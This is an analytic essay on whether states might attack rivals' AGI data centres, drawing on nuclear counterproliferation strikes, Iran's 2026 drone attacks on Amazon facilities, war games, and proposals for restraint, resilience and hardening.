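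The finding that belief about the threat mattered and the expected consequences of acting did not gives only limited support to the argument from stakes, because the study covers countries that did not yet have nuclear weapons. These countries could usually do no more to an attacker than fight a conventional war, and several could not do even that. Governments that discount the risk of losing some aircraft may not discount the risk of losing their capitals. Individual decisions also suggest that consequences mattered, since Bush cited political consequences in 2007 and Indian officials feared condemnation in the 1980s. Fuhrmann acknowledges that many of the factors he discusses were not statistically significant, which with so few cases may mean only that the data could not detect their effect.

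Every non-nuclear country whose nuclear programme was attacked had a non-democratic government at the time, even though democracies including Britain, France, India and Australia also built or considered building a bomb. Fuhrmann suggests that outsiders expect autocrats to be less predictable. If the same pattern held for AI, Chinese data centres would be likelier targets than American ones. But this may understate the risk to the American ones, because most of the attackers were democracies or were already at war with the target, and Chinese leaders have no obvious reason to think an elected American government is more predictable.

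Israel is widely believed to have had nuclear weapons since the late 1960s, and its peacetime strikes on Iraq, Syria and Iran were meant to keep it the only country in the region with them. Egypt, which was trying to stop an Israeli monopoly from forming, made plans to attack but did not carry them out. This fits Burdette and Demelash's view that states are more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. However, all three attacks were by one country with an unusual history.

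### The data centres Iran hit

For a day or two after the drone strikes of March 2026, it wasn't clear that Iran had meant to hit Amazon's data centres. Amazon at first said only that "objects" had struck one of its buildings, and an analyst at the consultancy Gartner thought the site was probably not the target, according to the Daily Tribune's *Amazon site exposed in Middle East conflict* (2026). Iran then confirmed that it had targeted Amazon, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. If Iran had kept quiet or denied it, the company and the American government might still be arguing about whether the damage was accidental. A visible missile or drone strike can therefore leave the attacker's purpose in doubt, even when everybody knows who launched it.

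Iran put two of the three zones in Amazon's Emirati region out of action. Amazon divides each of its regions into at least three zones, all within 100 kilometres of one another, so that one can take over from another. The sites had guards, fences and cameras to keep out intruders, but these could not stop drones. The attack caused only local outages, whereas earlier software failures at Amazon had disrupted services all over the world, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). AP also quotes Mike Chapple, who teaches information technology at the University of Notre Dame, as saying that Amazon can usually lose a single data centre without much trouble but that losing several in one zone could leave too little capacity.

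Repairs have been slow. Within days, Amazon warned that recovery would be "prolonged" (Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026) and told customers to move their work elsewhere. More than six months later, one facility in Abu Dhabi and another in Bahrain were still mostly offline, according to MSN's *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026), and some customers had lost data for good, as Tangermann reported. In July, Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). Armed forces at war have strong reason to exaggerate such claims, so this one is best treated as a sign that Iran still wanted to be seen attacking these sites.

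The United States and Iran were already at war when Iranian drones struck Amazon's buildings, so the attack did not start the conflict. The reported American or Israeli strike on a data centre in Tehran that month may have been retaliation in kind, or the data centre may have been just one of many targets. There is little sign that the United States treated the loss of Amazon's buildings as a reason for new kinds of attack. The American military runs an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude on Amazon's cloud but did not disclose whether the strikes affected its operations, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*.

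The attacks may have done more harm to the region's future in AI than to anything running at the time. The Emirates had planned a five-gigawatt complex, with OpenAI as its first tenant, taking up to a fifth of the capacity. By September 2026 OpenAI had not signed a lease, according to people quoted in the report on MSN. The delay may have nothing to do with drones, but if it does, a state could slow a rival's AI by frightening investors and insurers, without destroying any models. That would be cheaper than the campaign most writers on AGI imagine. The owner of the lost project might also find it harder to say what had been attacked, and so what to retaliate for.

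### How far the record applies to AGI

All the peacetime attacks were on countries without nuclear weapons. Kenneth Waltz, a political scientist who thought nuclear weapons made states more careful, found it hard to imagine a preventive strike on a country that had or might have them. The one attack that counts against this view came in 1991, when Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel's nuclear site at Dimona and missed. Iraq must have assumed that Israel had nuclear weapons. Israel, under heavy American pressure to stay out of the Gulf War, did not retaliate. Iraq was already under attack from a large coalition and hoped to provoke Israel, so this was very different from a preventive war between equals. But it shows that nuclear weapons don't always deter attacks on a country's most sensitive sites.

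India and Pakistan in the 1980s come a little closer. India had tested a nuclear device in 1974, and Pakistan was on the verge of having one. Fuhrmann thinks war would have been possible, and perhaps likely, if Indira Gandhi had gone ahead with a strike on Pakistan's nuclear facilities. Nobody can check that judgment, but it is a reminder that leaders usually did not strike when they expected a war. A list of strikes without wider wars therefore consists mostly of strikes that leaders thought were unlikely to cause one.

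AI also lacks the bottleneck that made Osiraq an attractive target. Israel could set back Iraq's nuclear programme by destroying one reactor, and Syria's by destroying another. Iran had at least six important facilities when Fuhrmann was writing, and he thought this made success much less likely. An American or Chinese AI programme would include dozens of commercial data centres, trained researchers and files that somebody can copy to another continent in minutes. Bombing would not remove the knowledge of how to build the next model. Amazon's customers in the Gulf could move their work elsewhere in days, and a laboratory with enough spare chips might do the same.

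The largest training runs are less dispersed, however, because they need enormous numbers of chips working closely together. The Daily Tribune points out that the AI boom has produced campuses that use gigawatts of electricity and house billions of dollars' worth of equipment. A single such campus could be a bottleneck for a year or two. An attacker that wanted only a delay, for instance to finish its own system first, might think that long enough.

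Nuclear programmes resemble AI most in that civilian work is hard to tell from military work. Reactors that make electricity or medical isotopes can also make plutonium. India used a Canadian-supplied research reactor for its 1974 test, and France took plutonium for its weapons from civilian power stations. Israel bombed Iraq's Osiraq reactor even though Iraq had let inspectors in, because Israeli leaders judged the reactor by what they thought of Saddam. Some people suspected that Algeria wanted a bomb too, but Israel left it alone, partly because the two countries had never fought a major war. If leaders treat data centres the same way, their general opinion of the rival will matter more than anything they learn about a particular building.

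The nuclear cases may understate the danger from AGI in one respect. Governments that feared a rival's bomb mostly feared attack or blackmail by one country, and they could hope to get a bomb of their own later. Some of those who fear AGI expect the winner to dominate everybody and stay ahead forever. A leader who believed that would have more reason to fight than Begin or Kennedy had. Japan in 1941 is the only case here in which leaders faced anything like this prospect, and it is the one that ended in a world war, though a single case is weak evidence.

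### What exercises add

Since no government has faced this decision, researchers have asked people to simulate it. Predd and colleagues found that belief in a first-mover advantage went with a more aggressive response in sessions of a scenario called Two Moonshots, which RAND ran six times. Participants played senior officials advising the American president in a simulated meeting of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, and someone playing the national security adviser kept the discussion moving. RAND uses the same format for other scenarios about the day after AGI.

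In the first turn, American intelligence reported that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company said its system had crossed what it considered the threshold for AGI and asked the government for help. Participants had to decide how far to believe each claim, and they wanted the government to be able to determine quickly whether the first country to build AGI would keep a lasting lead.

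Participants' views of the American lead in AI affected how seriously they considered options that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Those most worried about falling behind wanted to speed up American work or hinder China's, while those more worried about the technology's safety were willing to give up some of the lead in return for an understanding with Beijing. Participants' sense of how much time they had depended on how they understood "AGI".

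Many of the measures participants discussed were peaceful, such as public investment, looser energy regulations and giving companies access to classified data. The summary does not mention anyone proposing to bomb a Chinese data centre. The sessions therefore support one step in the argument from stakes, that belief in a decisive lead makes people more tolerant of risk, but they don't show that this tolerance extends to war. They also don't show that the belief came first, since participants who were already hawkish about China may have been quicker to believe that the lead would be decisive. Because everyone took the American side, nobody had to decide how Beijing would respond.

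Players have gone further in another war game, designed by Ross Gruetzemacher and his colleagues and cited by Katzke and Futerman, in which some teams play technology companies. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that the governments that turn to force do so to stop the leader from deploying its system. The designers say this worry has grown over time. They base this partly on what the people running the sessions remember and how their own views have changed. It is useful to know that players think of using force without prompting, but how often they use it in a game is a poor guide to how often Washington or Beijing would, especially if word spreads that the game tends to end in war.

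A controlled experiment can avoid some of these problems. In 2023 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran crisis games between nuclear-armed states and randomly varied what players knew about the rival's level of AI. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports that the rival's AI had no observable effect on the strategies players chose. Random assignment makes this a better test than comparing people's existing opinions. But the AI in these games helped armed forces process information and plan operations, and nobody told the players that it would soon decide who ruled the world. The result therefore mostly suggests that ordinary military AI doesn't frighten people into escalating.

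Researchers could test the argument from stakes more directly by assigning beliefs at random. Trusted advisers would tell half the teams that AGI will give the first country a permanent advantage, and the other half that the follower will catch up within two years. All the teams would then face the same strike on the same data centre, with no nuclear forces nearby. If the teams that expected a permanent advantage escalated much more often, that would be evidence that perceived stakes can drive escalation without any confusion about the target.

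Even a good exercise may not change the mind of a leader who sees no alternative to war. In the summer of 1941, Japan's Total War Research Institute had young officials and officers simulate a war with the United States. In late August, more than three months before Pearl Harbor, they presented their conclusion to the cabinet that Japan would do well at first, run short of oil and shipping, and lose. Tojo Hideki, then army minister and soon to be prime minister, reportedly praised their desk work but told them that real wars did not go according to plan.

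## What each view implies for preventing escalation

If a war over AI infrastructure is most likely to start when one side misreads a strike, governments should make strikes easier to interpret. If leaders might fight while fully understanding the situation, governments would also have to change what each expects to lose if the other gets AGI first.

### Making strikes harder to misread

A state worried about misreading could keep its frontier models apart from its nuclear forces and tell its rival that it had done so. It could also say in advance what it would treat as an attack on those forces. After a strike, the attacker could use a direct line, like the one Washington and Beijing agreed to set up in 2026, to say what it had hit and that the strike was over.

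All of this is easier if military computing can be told apart from civilian computing. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, expect AI to make this harder unless governments intervene. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because inspectors could not check a limit on it without also seeing military and commercial secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies instead agree on visible markers for military AI, such as isolated networks or distinct hardware. Governments have created such differences before. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in similar ways, but by the 1970s they had put the missiles in remote underground silos and kept the space rockets above ground.

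If misreading is the main danger, these steps deal with its cause. In the earlier two-by-two comparison, they would move a state from entangled to separate systems, where it should respond to a strike with restraint. The steps would help much less with a government that thinks a rival's training run will end its independence. Vaynman and Volpe largely leave such a government out, assuming that the major powers will reach each AI milestone at nearly the same time.

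Separating AI facilities from nuclear command could even make a strike more likely. In the earlier example, a leader who put the chance of being dominated at 0.6 would accept up to a 22 per cent risk of major war. Suppose the rival's AI shares buildings with its nuclear command, and he thinks a strike carries a 30 per cent risk, so he holds back. If the rival moves its nuclear command elsewhere and the risk falls to 10 per cent, he strikes, and the chance of a war starting this way rises from zero to 10 per cent. This is a poor reason to mix AI with nuclear command, because doing so could turn a crisis over something else into a nuclear one. It suggests that separation works best alongside measures that weaken the motive to attack.

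Regular talks may help a little with motive too. Patell and Guest think the talks would let Washington learn whether its promises sounded believable and whether a rival was considering an attack. They could also give a rival some evidence that American aims hadn't changed. But private assurances are "cheap talk", since a government that planned to dominate would also offer them.

### Promising not to dominate

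Patell and Guest's strategy of restraint targets the motive for escalation. The United States would commit not to threaten other states' survival, even if it came to possess AI that made this easy, but it could keep building the AI. They answer the complaint that this is a concession to adversaries by pointing out that a preventive war would do great harm to Americans too, even if they won.

They see two ways the United States could make the commitment believable. It could send costly signals, which reveal its intentions or change its incentives because it loses something by giving them or by going back on them. Or it could offer what they call foreclosure guarantees, which would make domination extremely difficult or impossible.

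To show good faith, a government has to accept a cost that depends on how it behaves later. Spending a large sum now doesn't work, because a government that planned to dominate would have even more to gain from avoiding a preventive attack, and so would pay as well. One of Patell and Guest's examples is to keep a large number of American AI chips in a country where Washington has little control. American developers could use them remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise.

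The first obstacle is that penalties may not deter a state with a decisive advantage, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. In their model, the promise holds only if the penalty is at least as large as what an aggressive government would gain from dominance. A government that could have lasting supremacy might give up the chips, or use its new weapons to take them back. The host could reduce this risk by being ready to destroy the chips at the first sign of aggression, since the United States would then have to attack the host and the victim at the same time. Another weakness is that a third country might destroy the chips and remove the penalty, as Iran's strikes on Amazon's buildings in the Gulf suggest.

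Political penalties also have gaps. Patell and Guest suggest giving Congress more say over the use of force, so that a president who ignored it would face political penalties at home. But a 2014 bill on consulting Congress covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week. A quick first strike with AI-designed weapons might fall outside that definition.

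The second obstacle is that intentions may change, which they call the type shift problem. They suppose that a restrained government has some chance, p, of turning aggressive by the time it gains its advantage. The rival compares its loss from a preventive war, c, with its larger loss from being dominated, V, and holds back only if p is no more than c/V. If it would lose 20 from war and 80 from domination, it will tolerate at most a 25 per cent chance that the government turns aggressive. A penalty big enough to restrain the most aggressive government that might come to power would also restrain one that turned aggressive later. Changing intentions are therefore a problem mainly because such a large penalty is hard to arrange.

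The model assumes that the rival would rather fight than be dominated. If the rival expected a nuclear war and thought that worse than domination, it would hold back regardless of what it believed about Washington.

Restraint is easier for a rival that is unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible or who would get it first. Suppose Chinese leaders think there is a 70 per cent chance that such an advantage is possible, an 80 per cent chance that the United States would get it first if so, and a 60 per cent chance that it would then use it against them. Multiplying these gives a danger of about 34 per cent. If they would tolerate only 25 per cent, American promises would need to lower the last figure from 60 to just under 45 per cent. If they were certain about the first two points, the promises would have to lower it to 25. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate why Patell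 and Guest think modest measures might be enough in practice. Patell and Guest doubt that the same measures could reassure a rival that was certain of all three points.

Guarantees would avoid the problem of setting a large enough penalty. One possibility is the active shield, a weapon with built-in limits on its use in attack. For example, the United States could program a long-range missile to disable itself if it entered the rival's airspace. This limit would depend only on the missile's location. A weapon that fired only after an enemy attack would have to detect the attack, and either side might try to fool it. The rival would also need to know that the limits were still in place, that they applied to most of the American arsenal and that nobody was building replacements without them. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such a loss of sovereignty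 today.

Even if the rival fully believed a promise of restraint, that promise would cover only its survival, not the later disputes that Fearon's declining state expects to lose. A missile that could not reach Beijing would do little to reassure Chinese leaders about Taiwan or trade. Restraint therefore addresses the fear of conquest better than the fear of permanent weakness, and Washington would have to give up much more to address the second fear.

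### Protecting, threatening and reassuring

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller groups the ways to prevent an attack on AI into three approaches. Patell and Guest's strategy belongs to the third.

A state can make an attack on its AI look unlikely to succeed by building missile defenses, hiding or hardening its sites, and keeping enough spare capacity to recover quickly. It has to pay for most of this in advance, even if no one ever attacks. An attacker can also target whatever remains exposed, such as a power line, a chip plant or a researcher. Mueller notes that protection could extend to destroying the rival's means of attack first, which could itself start a major war.

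A state can threaten to punish an attacker, but such threats are hard to believe when the attack is small or hidden, as the case of sabotage showed. The ways of making them more believable have drawbacks. Placing data centres near civilians would make a strike seem more likely to escalate, which is also why Hendrycks and colleagues want them built far from cities. Announcing an exact red line may encourage an opponent to go right up to it.

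A state can also reassure its rival and reward it for leaving things as they are. The United States might share some technology with Chinese firms, be more open about its plans, or even leave its own AI open to attack. Mueller thinks rewards work best when they depend on the other side's continued good behavior. He also warns that reputations change slowly and that a rival will notice whatever fits its existing suspicions. If American companies race as fast as they can while officials promise restraint, he would expect Beijing to judge American intentions by the companies' behavior.

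The approaches conflict in several ways. A state can't make its data centres as safe as possible and also leave them vulnerable to show good faith. Sharing technology may reduce suspicion, but it also gives a rival better tools for an attack. The forces needed for punishment can look like forces for a first strike, which is a particular problem if misreading is the main danger.

Mueller finds a few measures that largely avoid these conflicts. Spare computing capacity gives a rival little to fear. Better tools for tracing covert attacks make the threat of punishment more believable and could also stop a government from blaming the wrong country for a failed training run. However, private companies own most American AI and may refuse to pay for backup systems they don't think they need.

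He also advises a state leading the race not to oversell what AGI could do for its armed forces if its rival already feels insecure. This is the easiest way to reduce the rival's motive to escalate, since it requires no treaty or new weapons. But the American government has fairly little influence over how AGI is portrayed compared with companies seeking investment.

### Riding out the transition

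Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, turn part of this advice into a strategy for the United States. They think an all-out race, driven by the expectation that the winner would gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage, would seriously endanger American security. They propose making the American AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled military capabilities. The strategy aims to avoid disaster whatever course the technology takes, rather than to win the race or slow it, and it draws on the developments that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable.

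If the perceived stakes of AGI can drive escalation, Rideout could help prevent it. A rival would have less to gain from striking an industry that would soon recover, and Washington would have less reason to strike China because it would expect to cope if China got AGI first. But American resilience might worsen Beijing's fears by making Chinese leaders more certain that they couldn't stop the United States, so the strategy would probably do more good if both countries followed it.

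Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes an alternative to MAIM, the scheme for deterring bids for AI dominance with threats of sabotage. He doubts that a country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in a rival's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He also thinks MAIM is based on a misunderstanding of the Cold War. Nuclear peace, he argues, depended on each side being able to retaliate after a first strike, not on constant threats to strike first.

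He calls his alternative Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and Washington would avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggested it wanted to subjugate anyone. It would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI and keep investing enough to avoid falling decisively behind. The most important part is making the AI industry and the rest of society more resilient, including through better cybersecurity and plans for running essential services after an attack.

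Promises not to attack are the weakest part. In Root's basic game, both countries choose sabotage, which suggests that breaking such promises would be tempting. Mazarr accepts that there is too little trust for promises to be enough, and sees them as a base for further steps. His investment plan could also undermine them, because a government that spends heavily to avoid falling behind may look to its rival like one that is trying to win.

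Mazarr's strategy depends on superintelligence arriving through many small advances, at different speeds in different fields. In biology, he expects even a very intelligent system to face problems too complex to solve quickly, and discoveries would still need testing and manufacture. No single moment would then offer total dominance or force a rival to act, and he thinks leaders on both sides could see this. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right that AI could compress a decade of progress into a year, Mazarr's promises and plans would be harder to sustain just when leaders most needed them. He argues that resilience would still cushion the shock. That seems plausible for a cyberattack on hospitals or power plants, but less so when a rival expects to lose its nuclear deterrent within months.

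### When protection invites a heavier attack

Mueller and Mazarr both recommend hardening AI infrastructure, while Hendrycks and colleagues advise governments not to fortify their data centres. Hardening reduces what an attacker can expect to achieve. But a rival that can no longer hack into a data centre might use missiles instead, and one that can't destroy a buried site with conventional missiles might consider more destructive weapons.

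The earlier example shows how this could happen. The leader puts the chance of being dominated at 0.6 and rates the harm from domination at 80 and from a major war at 100. Suppose he thinks covert sabotage has a 20 per cent chance of stopping the rival and a 3 per cent risk of causing war, while a missile strike has a 50 per cent chance of stopping the rival and a 20 per cent risk of causing war. Either would also do him direct harm that he rates at 2. The table gives the net gain he expects from each.

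| What the rival protects against | Sabotage | Missile strike | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.6 | 2 | Sabotage |
| Sabotage only (its chance of success falls to 5 per cent) | −2.6 | 2 | Missile strike |
| Both (a missile strike's chance of success also falls, to 40 per cent) | −2.6 | −2.8 | Nothing |

Better cybersecurity alone raises the risk of war the leader is willing to run from 3 to 20 per cent. Protection against both cyberattacks and missile strikes stops him from attacking, and it doesn't have to be perfect, because he gives up on missiles once he thinks their chance of success is below about 46 per cent. A leader who put the chance of domination at 10 per cent would not attack in any of the three cases. Better cybersecurity alone is therefore most likely to backfire with the most frightened leaders, and the missile strike they turn to is also easier to misread.

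A government can improve its software defences in weeks or months, while burying a data centre takes years, so for a while its sites may resist hackers but not missiles. Digging could also alarm a rival into striking before the site was finished. Spreading computing over several ordinary sites could avoid some of these problems, though this would be harder for the largest training runs. Companies already build many data centres for commercial reasons, so a few more would be less alarming than a bunker, and spare capacity reduces the value of both sabotage and missile strikes.

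### What to tell leaders

*Early US policy priorities for AGI*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that the American government's first task is to understand what is coming. It says that in 2025 only a handful of people across the three branches of government understood this, and almost nobody took AI companies seriously when they said they meant to build superintelligence. Without a strong awakening in government, the group expects company leaders to make the most important choices.

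People who worry about misreading have good reason to support briefing leaders before a crisis, since informed leaders are less likely to misjudge a rival's progress or panic over a new model. Leaders who know nothing until a crisis would have to form their views in days. But the same briefing could also convince a president that the country that comes second in the race to AGI will lose everything. In the exercises that Predd and colleagues ran, a similar belief was associated with more aggressive advice.

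Part of this conflict comes from combining two claims in one warning. A leader can learn that companies are trying to build superintelligence, and that it might escape their control, without being told that whoever builds it first will dominate everyone else. Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness makes both claims, warning that "the free world's very survival will be at stake" in the race. The evidence for the claim about dominance is much weaker, and Fearon gives strong reasons to doubt it when the rival has nuclear weapons.

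Separating the claims doesn't fully remove the conflict. An adviser may honestly believe that the first state will dominate, and Mueller's advice not to oversell AGI gives that adviser little guidance. A warning about loss of control could also give a government a reason to attack, because a rival's runaway system would threaten its own people too. Advisers can at least say how uncertain they are, how soon the other side might catch up, and what a rival could do with its lead. Officials in Washington became less afraid of China's bomb in 1964 after analysts had worked through what China could do with it.

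Rivals also hear what a government tells its own officials and public. Patell and Guest suggest that the Pentagon could signal restraint by letting more members of Congress oversee secret weapons programmes that draw on AI. Announcing the change might suggest to rivals that such weapons were close. Patell and Guest think the benefits would probably outweigh this risk, because the announcement would be only weak evidence of a decisive advantage. However, a rival that already feared such an advantage might treat the announcement as stronger evidence.
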